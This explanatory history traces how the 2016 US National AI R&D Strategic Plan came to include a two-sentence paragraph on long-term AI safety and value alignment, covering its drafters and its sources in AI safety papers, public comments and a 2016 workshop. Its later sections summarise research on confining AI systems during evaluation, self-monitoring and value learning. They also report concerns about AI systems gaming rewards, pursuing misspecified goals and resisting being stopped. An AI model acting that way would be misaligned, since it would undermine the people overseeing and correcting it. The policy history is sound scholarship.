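# Long-term AI safety and value alignment in the US National AI R&D Strategic Plans

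## What are the National AI R&D Strategic Plans, and what did they say about long-term safety?

The National AI Research and Development (R&D) Strategic Plans are a series of US government documents that set out which kinds of artificial intelligence research federal agencies should support. The White House issued the first in October 2016, under President Obama, and the Trump and Biden administrations each issued an update. The plans cover topics ranging from robot perception to the supply of trained researchers. A less expected passage in the 2016 plan, headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", called for research on how to keep AI systems safe if they ever become able to rewrite their own software. This long-term safety paragraph is two sentences long, and the 2019 update repeated it word for word.

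Four documents matter for this history, all from the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal agencies coordinate science policy.

- October 2016: *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of AI and the policy questions around it, with a cover letter dated 12 October. This is the policy report.
- October 2016: *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), its companion on research, with a cover letter dated 13 October and seven strategies.
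- June 2019: *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the first update, with eight strategies.
- May 2023: *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the second update, with nine.

The policy report and the first plan appeared together, timed to a White House conference in Pittsburgh on 13 October 2016. The Computing Research Association's *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference and the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2016) said the plan had "received less press" than the policy report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, announced both documents in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which quoted the policy report's conclusion and gave the plan a single sentence.

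### The institutions

Three bodies stand behind the plans, and their abbreviations are easy to confuse.

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. According to the 2016 plan, its tasks are to give the president and senior staff technical advice, to ensure that policy rests on sound science, and to coordinate the government's own scientific work. OSTP also has a small role in the budget. According to the 2023 update, it helps the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's spending request, with a yearly review of federal research.

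OSTP's director manages the NSTC, which is essentially a set of committees of officials from different agencies. In 2016 it had five committees, covering science, technology, science and technology education, the environment, and homeland and national security. Each had subcommittees and working groups.

One of the subcommittees under the technology committee is NITRD, short for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development. The name covers both the subcommittee and the programme it guides, which goes back to the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. Through NITRD, agencies coordinate their research on computing, networks and software. The policy report describes it as the channel through which the government managed its support for unclassified AI research, and names the main funders:

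- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk military research;
- the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies;
- the National Science Foundation, the main federal source of grants for university computer science;
- the National Institutes of Health;
- the Office of Naval Research.

According to the 2016 plan, the government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015. Several NITRD working groups dealt with parts of AI, but none was responsible for coordinating that research as a whole.

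In May 2016 the White House announced a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and artificial intelligence. The subcommittee wrote the policy report. On 15 June it passed the research plan to NITRD, which formed a task force of agency officials to write it. The two documents, released in October 2016, therefore came from two groups with some members in common.

The 2019 update describes an arrangement with three levels. At the top, a Select Committee on AI brought together the heads of the departments and agencies that do most of the government's AI research. Below it, the machine learning subcommittee was responsible for keeping the strategic plan up to date. Programme managers and technical experts met in an AI R&D Interagency Working Group under NITRD, and reported each year on what the government was spending. The 2016 plan had recommended that NITRD consider forming such a group.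 All three levels were still in place for the 2023 update, by which time Congress had added a National AI Initiative Office, inside OSTP, as a central point of contact.

### What a strategic plan can and cannot do

A federal R&D strategic plan sets out research priorities across agencies. Such plans are fairly common. In the first half of 2016 alone, the government produced plans for big data, cybersecurity and privacy research. The AI plan describes itself as a "high-level framework", meant for identifying gaps in the research and tracking the money that agencies spend to fill them.

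The plan sets no research agenda for any agency. Each agency continues to choose priorities that fit its mission, legal authority and budget, in the hope that these choices will together match the plan. The heads of the NITRD subcommittee stressed this in the letter that accompanied the plan. Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote in his letter with the 2019 update that it defined no agency agendas either, but did supply "an expectation for the overall portfolio". NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* likewise describes the plan as a guide for agencies, which invest in areas that suit their missions.

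Nor does a plan come with money. Congress appropriates funds to agencies, and the agencies divide them among programmes. A topic on the list could reach a laboratory only by way of several other decisions: an agency had to judge that the topic fell within its mission, find room for it in a budget, open a programme or widen an existing one, and then pick proposals. The nearest thing to an instruction in the 2016 plan is the first of its two closing recommendations, which concerns an "implementation framework" that agencies should work out together through NITRD. Even there the drafters wrote only that funding programmes "may need to be established". (The second recommendation is for a study of the AI research workforce.)

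In 2017, a National Science Foundation official who wanted to fund research on how to confine an AI system during tests could have cited the plan as White House support. But the plan did not oblige the foundation to agree, and it did not increase the foundation's budget.

The Congressional Research Service reported in *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, that some experts think the NSTC has too little authority over the agencies whose research it coordinates. A later briefing from the same service, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), classed the council as an advisory body and listed the effectiveness of federal science coordination among the open issues for Congress. Both briefings discuss science policy in general, but these concerns are especially relevant to a topic that no single agency clearly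 covers, since it depends more than most on coordination.

The plans have practical uses. Officials can cite the agreed priorities when they defend a budget line, and a shared list makes it possible to check later what the agencies did about each item. The White House can also back these priorities. In an executive order of February 2019, President Trump directed the heads of agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority when they drew up their budgets, "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions". But the order favoured AI research as a whole and left agencies free to choose among the many topics in the plan.

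The plans also do not set regulations. The 2016 plan disclaims any intention of setting policy on the research or use of AI. The 2019 update is "by design" only about research priorities, and the 2023 update leaves governance to other federal documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework. The long-term safety paragraph therefore calls for research and places no duty on anyone who builds AI systems.

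The subcommittee that commissioned the plan wanted federal money to go where industry was unlikely to invest. The drafters assumed that companies would spend more and more on AI but would still underinvest in some important research, because its benefits spread to everyone and no single company could capture enough of them to justify the cost. Economists call this the underinvestment problem of public goods. An item's inclusion in the plan therefore suggests that the drafters thought the market would not supply enough of that research, though they did not argue the case item by item.

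### Where the paragraph sits

The 2016 plan has seven strategies, which cover long-term investment in AI research (Strategy 1), better ways for people and AI systems to work together (2), the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI (3), safety and security (4), shared datasets and test environments (5), standards and benchmarks (6), and the research workforce (7). The plan presents Strategies 3 to 7 as foundations on which all AI research depends, and notes that the numbering does not imply an order of importance.

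Strategy 4 starts on page 27 and ends on page 30. It begins from the idea that people need assurance that an AI system will operate safely, securely and under control before it goes into wide use. The drafters then give four reasons why this is hard:

- Many systems work in surroundings too complex for anyone to test every situation in advance.
- A system that goes on learning after its release may behave in ways that are hard to predict.
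- Human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions, so the goals that programmers write down may not be the goals they had in mind. The plan's term for this is "goal misspecification".
- People respond to machines in different ways, and their responses affect how safely the machines perform.

The drafters wanted more investment in five areas to deal with these problems. The first is explainability, since doctors, for instance, need to know why a system has suggested a diagnosis. The second is trust, which covers reliable design, usable interfaces and training for operators. The third is verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its formal specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. The fourth is security against attacks, including those specific to machine learning, such as tampering with training data. The fifth is long-term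 safety and value alignment.

The paragraph on this fifth area opens with the possibility that AI systems will eventually make substantial changes to their own software. It then lists four things for researchers to develop: systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' original goals, ways to confine a system until it has been evaluated, ways for a system to infer what its users want, and value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification", which would hold even as the system rewrote itself.

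The paragraph on long-term safety is just over ninety words long, about the same as the one on explainability, and the other neighbouring paragraphs are also brief. Unlike some of them, it gives no example of work under way. The pages on verification include a box about a NASA system that detects faults in spacecraft and aircraft, and the paragraph on security mentions a DARPA contest in which AI programs countered cyber attacks. The plan names no agency, programme or deadline for long-term safety.

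The 2016 plan's discussion of long-term safety and alignment was also easy to miss. The contents page lists the strategies but not the research areas within them, and the executive summary describes Strategy 4 as a search for systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy", without mentioning the long term or alignment.

### Three terms

*Value alignment* means making an AI system's goals match what its designers, users or society want. The plan uses the term in the heading without defining it, but its entry on goal misspecification, two pages earlier, describes what happens when those goals don't match. That entry covers AI systems in general, not only future self-modifying systems. The plan therefore treats a basic alignment problem as a current one, but reserves the term "value-alignment" for the long term.

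The plan uses *recursive self-improvement* to mean that an AI system substantially modifies its own software without human programmers. Other writers often use the phrase to mean more. The policy report describes a related idea, the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until machines far surpass people. The plan's long-term safety paragraph does not address how fast a system might improve or whether it would exceed human ability. It would cover even a fairly modest program that could alter its own goals.

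*General AI* is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI handles one kind of task; the plan's examples were IBM's Watson, which won at the quiz game Jeopardy!, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go. The long-term safety paragraph does not mention general AI. Strategy 1 does, calling for sustained federal research towards it and reporting that most AI researchers believed it to be decades away. The policy report also put general AI decades away, and judged that concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

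## Who drafted the 2016 plan?

A task force of thirteen federal officials wrote the 2016 plan in about fifteen weeks, with help from seventeen colleagues. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, co-chaired the task force. The plan lists all thirty names but does not match them to sections, so the official record does not show who wrote the long-term safety paragraph.

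### From announcement to publication

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and then deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced a series of public workshops and a new working group on AI. He announced them in a White House blog post, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose title the policy report later reused. The working group was the NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and artificial intelligence. Felten chaired it with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. Its members represented seven White House offices and twenty departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the CIA.

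The main dates are these:

- 3 May 2016: Felten announces the subcommittee and the workshops.
- 6 May: The subcommittee's charter takes effect.
- 24 May to 7 July: OSTP and its partners hold five workshops, including one on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June.
- 15 June: The subcommittee instructs NITRD to produce a research plan, and NITRD forms the task force.
- June to September: The task force drafts the plan while the subcommittee finishes the policy report, begun in May.
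- 6 September: OSTP publishes the 161 responses to its request for information.
- 12 and 13 October: The White House releases both documents.

The last entry covers two days because the sources differ. *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the law firm blog Inside Privacy, dates the policy report to 12 October. Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* describes the report and the plan as coming out on the same day, but the plan's letter is dated 13 October.

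The White House wanted a research plan from the start. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides Garris presented after the plan's release, lists the seven functions in the subcommittee's charter, including publishing a strategic plan for unclassified AI research "in consultation with NITRD". Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, the co-chairs of the NITRD subcommittee, wrote in their letter that the White House had directed the creation of a research strategy as part of the actions of 3 May. So the instruction of 15 June mainly settled who would write the plan.

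The 2016 plan is slightly inconsistent about who at NITRD received the instruction. Its executive summary names the NITRD subcommittee, while its introduction names the National Coordination Office, the permanent staff that supports the subcommittee. This may have made little difference in practice, since Biegel directed the office and co-chaired the subcommittee.

As the drafters summarised it, the instruction was for the plan to set clear priorities that served strategic research goals, concentrate on areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and deal with the supply of AI researchers. Neither safety nor the long term appears in that summary, although Biegel and Kurose wrote in their letter of looking "beyond near-term AI capabilities". If the summary is complete, the task force, or someone whose advice it took, decided to include long-term safety after 15 June.

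The task force drew on material from federal agencies, discussions at public meetings on AI, responses to OSTP's request for information, and published research. The Office of Management and Budget also collected data from every agency that invests in information technology research. Outside government, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had an article about the new subcommittee on its website the day after the instruction to NITRD. In *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, Conn (2016) called the federal system "woefully unprepared" for the benefits and challenges of AI.

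### The task force and its helpers

Each of the thirteen people on the task force came from a different federal body.

| Body | Official |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Lynne Parker, co-chair |
| IARPA | Jason Matheny, co-chair |
| DARPA | John Launchbury |
| Department of Energy | Robinson Pino |
| Department of Homeland Security | Scott Tousley |
| NASA | Nikunj Oza |
| National Institute of Justice | William Ford |
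| National Institutes of Health | Milton Corn |
| NIST | Michael Garris |
| National Security Agency | Steven Knox |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Richard Linderman |
| OSTP | Gregory Shannon |
| NITRD National Coordination Office | Faisal D'Souza, technical coordinator |

Four of the thirteen members (Matheny, Launchbury, Knox and Linderman) came from defence or intelligence. Felten was not a member, but Garris was, so Garris contributed to both documents.

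The acknowledgments thank seventeen more people who "helped write, edit, and review the document":

- National Science Foundation: Chaitan Baru, Tatiana Korelsky, Terence Langendoen, Hector Munoz-Avila and Sylvia Spengler
- Department of Defense: Ronald Ferguson and Dai Kim
- Naval Research Laboratory: Donald Sofge
- Department of Homeland Security: Eric Harder and Erin Kenneally
- NIST: KC Morris and Craig Schlenoff
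- NITRD: Nancy Forbes and Peter Lyster
- National Institutes of Health: Thomas Rindflesch
- Department of Transportation: David Kuehn
- Presidential Innovation Fellow: Eric Daimler

Universities and companies had no seats on the task force. The only route in from outside visible in the list is the fellowship that Daimler held, which temporarily brings people from industry and academia into government.

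The National Science Foundation had more people involved than any other agency, including a co-chair and five of the seventeen helpers. Kurose, one of the two officials who signed the plan's letter, also ran the foundation's computer science directorate, which included Parker's division. If the helpers wrote much of the plan, foundation staff probably did a good deal of the writing, though this doesn't show that the foundation controlled the text.

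Others could also have changed the text. Garris listed sixteen bodies that gave "input/approval", among them the Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, none of which has a named official on the task force or in the acknowledgments. He did not distinguish the agencies that suggested material from those that only signed off. The long-term safety paragraph passed a review involving several large agencies, including the main military and intelligence funders of research, but that does not mean the agencies endorsed it. An official clearing a forty-page document for the FBI would have had little reason to object to two sentences that did not commit the bureau to anything.

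Parker, a co-chair, later wrote an account of the process, "Creation of the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan", published in the summer 2018 issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 39, No. 2, pp. 25–32).

### Parker, Matheny and Felten before October 2016

#### Lynne Parker

Parker was a roboticist. According to *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D* (2025), a biography from the Tennessee economic development group ETEC, she earned her doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her dissertation was on ALLIANCE, a system that let teams of robots cooperate by sharing control among themselves, without a central machine. She began her research career at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, then set up a laboratory at the University of Tennessee that worked on robotics, machine learning, sensor networks and human-robot interaction.

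In 2016 she headed the National Science Foundation's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, where she managed a portfolio of AI grants. She had not been in government long, since Federal News Network put her federal service at seven years when she left in 2022. ETEC says she "led the development" of the plan, while Federal News Network says she co-led it, which fits the official list better.

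This biography does not mention long-term risk. The closest evidence of what worried her about AI is her remarks at an event in Washington in December 2018, two years after the plan. Federal News Network reported that she discussed systems that cannot explain their answers, attackers who poison training data, and an image classifier that could be tricked into mistaking a turtle for a rifle. These are the explainability and security problems that come earlier in Strategy 4. One news story about one event is weak evidence, and she may well have had broader concerns.

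#### Jason Matheny

Matheny had argued almost a decade earlier, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (*Risk Analysis*, 2007), that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if the events that might cause it were very unlikely.

The argument is based on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. About 6.6 billion people were alive in 2007, so a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would have saved 6,600 of them in expectation. Matheny also counted everyone who would live later if humanity survived, which makes the total much larger. He reviewed the difficulties of studying such risks and, as an example, estimated the cost-effectiveness of protecting the world from an asteroid large enough to end human life.

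He also suggested reasons why so few people had done this kind of analysis. Extinction might seem "impossible, inevitable, or, in either case, beyond our control". It might seem unimportant compared with the social problems that economists usually study with cost-effectiveness analysis, or the philosophical difficulties might seem too great.

In 2008 Matheny returned to the subject in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, written with the astronomer Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote it for a general audience just before the first test of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and they used the occasion to raise the wider question of extinction.

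At this stage Matheny was a health economist. A note on an online copy of his 2007 article describes him as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins who studied catastrophic risks and worked at the Center for Biosecurity on biological weapons and pandemics. His earlier employers included the Packard Foundation, the World Bank and a Washington think tank, the Center for Global Development.

Matheny, one of the plan's co-chairs, had argued in these publications for taking unlikely, very large disasters seriously. There is much less in them about his view of AI. The abstract of the 2007 article does not mention AI, and the worked example is an asteroid. But his argument applies to any hazard that might end humanity, so a reader who accepted it would have reason to fund research on dangerous AI systems even if such systems were decades away. The publications do not show whether Matheny made that case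 to the task force. Neither he nor Parker signed a statement in the plan; the letter at the front is from Biegel and Kurose.

#### Ed Felten

In his May 2016 announcement, just before the drafting began, Felten wrote that current AI was confined to narrow tasks and "isn't anything like the general, adaptable intelligence that humans exhibit". But he wrote that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways", and that people were increasingly relying on them for advice and to operate machinery, which made it harder to predict and control how complex technologies would behave.

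This is a worry about systems already in use or close to it. It overlaps with the concerns about unpredictable behaviour at the start of Strategy 4, but Felten's post does not go as far as discussing a machine that rewrites its own software. His subcommittee wrote the policy report, and John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the letter introducing it. They took a similar view of the timescale, and thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence across the board within twenty years.

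### Who wrote the paragraph?

Parker and Matheny chaired the task force whose members and staff developed the plan. Seventeen others helped to write, edit or review it. Felten and Garris chaired the subcommittee that had asked for it. Any more specific claim about who drafted the long-term safety paragraph is inference.

Matheny is the most natural guess. He is the only one of the three with known earlier publications on extinction, and as co-chair he was well placed to propose a topic or defend it against cuts. But the evidence is circumstantial. Those publications were eight and nine years old, and they do not explain the paragraph's technical content. Terms such as "confinement strategies" come from the AI safety literature, some of which the drafters cite in a footnote to Strategy 4. Anyone on the task force who had read those papers could have written such a summary. A co-chair might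 also have asked for the passage and left a colleague to write it.

Parker had the technical background to write the paragraph, and her division managed AI grants. The same is true of several others on the list, including those whose views on the long-term future of AI are unknown. The paragraph may also have had more than one author. Its four research topics, separated by semicolons, could easily be one person's list, but they could also be what remained after several people added items and an editor trimmed them.

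The drafters often illustrate a point with an agency's own work. A footnote on datasets, for example, refers to an IARPA request for information. It's reasonable to suspect that the agency concerned supplied the example. The long-term safety paragraph has no examples, so it lacks this kind of clue about who contributed to it.

The plan divides the history of AI into three "waves". In September 2018, DARPA launched AI Next, a $2 billion effort to develop what it called the third wave, as Federal News Network reported. The shared phrase could mean that Launchbury, DARPA's member of the task force, contributed the passage about waves, or that DARPA picked up the phrase from the plan.

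It seems unlikely that Garris, a member of the task force, was the main advocate for the paragraph on long-term safety. When he summarised the seven strategies in his slides, he listed every research area in Strategy 4 except that one. He wasn't avoiding distant prospects altogether, because he mentioned "general, scalable, human-like AI" under Strategy 1 on the same slide. But the omission is only a small sign, since he may have been keeping the list short.

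Early drafts, the task force's correspondence, the agencies' review comments or the recollections of the people involved could settle who drafted the plan.

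## Where did the paragraph's ideas come from?

Most of the long-term safety paragraph condenses ideas that AI researchers had already published. The drafters cited four works on AI safety in Strategy 4. Together, these works cover all four of the paragraph's research directions, one of which appears in nearly the same words. OSTP also collected public comments in the summer of 2016 and co-hosted a workshop on AI safety that June. Both could have influenced the paragraph, but this is harder to trace.

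### The works the drafters cited

The four works appear in a single footnote of NITRD's 2016 plan, after the words "See, for instance".

- Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five practical problems that can lead to accidents in machine learning. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.
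- Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, proposed research for the short term and the long term. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and was president of the Future of Life Institute.
- Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz wrote "Rise of Concerns about AI" (2015) for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Horvitz, of Microsoft, was a former president.
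- Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for general AI, from causing a catastrophe. Kaj Sotala gave as his affiliation the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe.

The footnote belongs to the sentence that introduces all five research areas of Strategy 4. The long-term safety paragraph has no footnote of its own, so the drafters did not credit any of its ideas to a specific work.

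The footnote's entry for Sotala and Yampolskiy shortens Sotala's name to "K. S.", misspells Yampolskiy's, and is the only one to give an exact day of publication, so someone may have pasted it in from another list. The same misspelling occurs in a Strategy 3 footnote to a different paper by Yampolskiy, so perhaps one person compiled both notes. The entry for *Concrete Problems* points to the paper's second version, from late July 2016, which means someone was still working on the footnote about six weeks after NITRD received its instructions.

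The drafters also used the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark in Strategy 3, on ethics, where they quote two sentences about the need to decide what good behaviour means in each area where people use AI. They attribute the sentences to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, but the same passage appears in the agenda behind the letter. The quotation differs from the published article in a few places (it has "ethical dimension" where the article has "ethical question"), so the drafters may have used another version or copied inexactly. The quotation shows that someone involved in the plan had access to the agenda, but the passage comes from the short-term half, so it is not evidence that the long-term half supplied the ideas in Strategy 4.

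### Comparing the texts

| Item in the paragraph | Closest match among the cited works | Closeness of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Software that makes substantial changes to itself | Russell and colleagues; Sotala and Yampolskiy | Same idea, different words |
| Self-monitoring | Dietterich and Horvitz | Very close, with the same key phrase |
| Confinement during evaluation | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Same key term, similar purpose |
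| Value learning | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Same key term, similar definition |
| Value frameworks that resist self-modification | Russell and colleagues | Same problem, different words |

The match on self-monitoring is the most striking. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that AI systems may need "self-monitoring architectures" to cope with surprising inputs. A higher-level process would watch the system, check that its behaviour is consistent with the designer's core intentions, and step in or raise an alarm if it is not. The plan calls for self-monitoring architectures that check for "behavioral consistency with the original goals of human designers". Both texts use the same name and describe the same check for consistency with the designer's aims, so it's hard to believe that this is a coincidence.

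But Dietterich and Horvitz were discussing software quality in products such as automated cars and home robots. The drafters applied the idea to systems that rewrite themselves, which is a much harder case.

The plan contains similar ideas elsewhere. Strategy 3 mentions Amitai and Oren Etzioni's "two-tier monitor architecture", in which a separate agent judges whether the working system's actions are legal and ethical. The passage on verification suggests that systems running for long periods may need to assess, diagnose and repair themselves. The drafters thus knew of several versions of self-monitoring, most of which had nothing to do with the distant future.

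The plan's use of the word "confinement" suggests that the idea came from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which has a section headed "AGI confinement" and traces the term to an older problem in computer security. Russell and colleagues write of "containers" and "containment", while Amodei and colleagues mention a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted software. The survey is also the best match for the plan's stated purpose. The plan aims to prevent the "release" of systems during evaluation, and the survey describes a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers to place an AGI in an isolated virtual world, where people could check that it was safe to release.

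The drafters left out the reservations in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that outside restraints might buy time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a superintelligent one. They still thought confinement was worth some investment as a first line of defence, though they worried it would give research teams a false sense of security.

Another section of the survey, *Value learning*, opens with an algorithm that observes people's behaviour, infers their preferences and tries to satisfy them. It then discusses Dewey's work on systems that start out uncertain about what people want. Sotala and Yampolskiy named value learning as one of the two most promising long-term approaches. Russell and colleagues recommended a related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's preferences from their behaviour.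 Amodei and colleagues mention it only in passing.

The plan's version is more modest than the survey's. Sotala and Yampolskiy mainly wanted to know how a powerful AGI could learn the values of humanity as a whole, including what people would want if they knew more. The drafters asked only for systems that could infer their users' values, goals or intentions, which would be a sensible aim for a personal assistant.

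The last item, value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification", is closest to the long-term half of the research agenda. Russell and colleagues called for work on verifying systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves", perhaps many times over, and said this topic was distinctive to long-term concerns. They explained that this was difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that another system much like itself is reliable. It was unclear whether anyone could get round this. The plan's "provably" fits the same formal approach, but this part of the agenda discusses verification in general and does not mention "value frameworks". The drafters may have combined this discussion with the one on values that follows it.

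*Concrete Problems* comes first in the footnote but contributed least to the paragraph, which mentions none of the paper's five problems (harmful side effects, gaming of the reward, oversight with limited feedback, safe exploration, and unfamiliar surroundings). Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers don't need to invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to needlessly speculative debates. Their paper fits better with "goal misspecification", which the drafters list among present-day difficulties. But it may not have been the source for that either, because the drafters' citation for the list is a 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's plans for autonomous systems.

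These works also suggest where the ideas began. Amodei and colleagues described a "Futurist Community" of academics and non-profits, and credited the Future of Humanity Institute with work on how AI systems might learn humanity's preferences and MIRI with work on the safety of very advanced AI. The long-term half of the research agenda cites several MIRI reports, as well as *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. So three of the four research directions seem to have come largely from a small group of organisations outside mainstream AI research. The fourth, self-monitoring, has its closest source in an article by two leaders of the field's main society.

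### The public comments

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the responses to its *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as one long file. Private individuals wrote most of the early pages. A truck driver feared for his industry's jobs, one respondent asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and another recommended "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

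MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* picks out the responses on AI safety and long-term outcomes. MIRI had submitted its own response and had a strong interest in the subject, so its selection is a good guide to the arguments people made but not to how common each view was.

Bostrom's response is the most obvious candidate for a source, because it also contains a list of four research topics for long-term safety. He called them "shovel ready":

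- scalable oversight, or keeping a learning system on course when people can give it little feedback;
- interruptibility, or making sure that a system has no incentive to resist when people try to stop it;
- reward hacking, or preventing a system from taking destructive shortcuts to its goal;
- value learning, or inferring what users prefer without asking them directly.

Of the items on Bostrom's list, only value learning also appears in the plan's paragraph. The wording there is close, since Bostrom asked how to "infer the preferences of human users". But a drafter working from his list would probably have kept more of it, such as interruptibility, which is easy to explain to officials.

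Andrew Critch, one of two MIRI researchers who responded, wrote that general AI would require alignment and control methods that could withstand a machine finding clever ways around its constraints. He recommended trying to break one's own system, a familiar practice in computer security. He also wanted a theory that would let researchers reason about a superintelligent machine before anyone switched it on, "even in testing phases". Like the plan's item on confinement, this is an argument for caution during evaluation, but Critch would not have been satisfied with confinement alone.

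Nate Soares, MIRI's director, wrote that researchers were worried about a system pursuing its programmed goals all too well when those goals were not quite what people intended, not about machines becoming conscious and rebelling. He thought foundational research could give very strong guarantees about how advanced systems would behave, and proposed bringing together specialists in machine learning, program verification and the mathematics of formal agents. His proposal has something in common with the plan's "provably resistant" frameworks. Soares advised against broad regulation. MIRI also recommended the agenda in *Concrete Problems* and research on systems that people can shut down and that have no incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown.

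Others argued for public funding. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that it would be important over the very long term to build systems that understand their users' values and act in line with them. He thought public funding could help researchers start this work before serious problems occurred. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that profits from AI were attracting investment in AI itself, which could leave too little for research on safety, ethics and policy. He asked for more funding for the topics in the research agenda, *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's programme.

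Aguirre's argument closely resembles the plan's case for federal spending on research that companies neglect. But the drafters already had that rationale from their 15 June instructions, so his response could at most have given them a reason to apply it to safety.

Several organisations were dismissive of superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. Sven Koenig, for the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM SIGAI), wrote that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and that it might never arrive. He considered both exaggerated pessimism and exaggerated optimism harmful, because people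 who overestimate a system may use it where it is likely to fail.

In AAAI's response, Stephen Smith reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and he warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But he also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and for funding for research in it. He wanted systems in critical roles to follow values aligned with those of their users and society, and admitted that it was still unclear how to build ethical principles into machines. He also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep control.

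Smith and Bostrom disagreed about superintelligence, but they could both have supported most of the long-term safety paragraph. Monitoring a system, testing it in isolation and teaching it what users want are all worthwhile even if general AI never arrives. Smith would presumably have objected to Day that a system can get out of control without being sentient; Smith's own example was high-speed trading. Even Hagemann, who thought private ventures such as OpenAI were already ahead of the government, quoted with apparent approval a Future of Life Institute statement in favour of supporting AI safety research. The main disagreement was therefore about whether superintelligence should shape the government's view of AI now, and a sceptic could think it should not and still want to fund safety research.

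The drafters listed the responses among their sources but cite none of them in Strategy 4. The responses show that terms such as "value alignment" were in wide use. Critch and GoodAI, a company trying to build general AI, both used that term, and Aguirre wrote of "values alignment". Members of the task force could therefore have come across it without reading a specialist paper.

### The Pittsburgh workshop

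The workshop is more directly linked to the drafters, because two members of the task force spoke there. It took place at Carnegie Mellon University on 28 June 2016, less than two weeks after NITRD received its instructions. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, the university's Spice (2016) wrote that the workshop would bring together 17 experts and that OSTP expected to use the discussion in its public report on AI.

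The university held a separate technical workshop the day before, as preparation. OSTP co-sponsored only the public event. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) includes these speakers:

- 27 June (technical workshop): Felten of OSTP; Horvitz; Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*; Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute; Robert Rahmer of IARPA; and William Scherlis, Andrew Moore, Tom Mitchell and Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon.
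- 28 June (public workshop): Jason Matheny of IARPA and John Launchbury of DARPA, both members of the task force; Dietterich; Andy Grotto of the National Security Council; Reid Simmons of the National Science Foundation; Jeannette Wing of Microsoft; and others from universities, Google, Uber and the car parts company ZF.

Two of the four works in the plan's footnote therefore had authors who spoke in Pittsburgh, and Mallah had contributed heavily to the first draft of a third, the research agenda.

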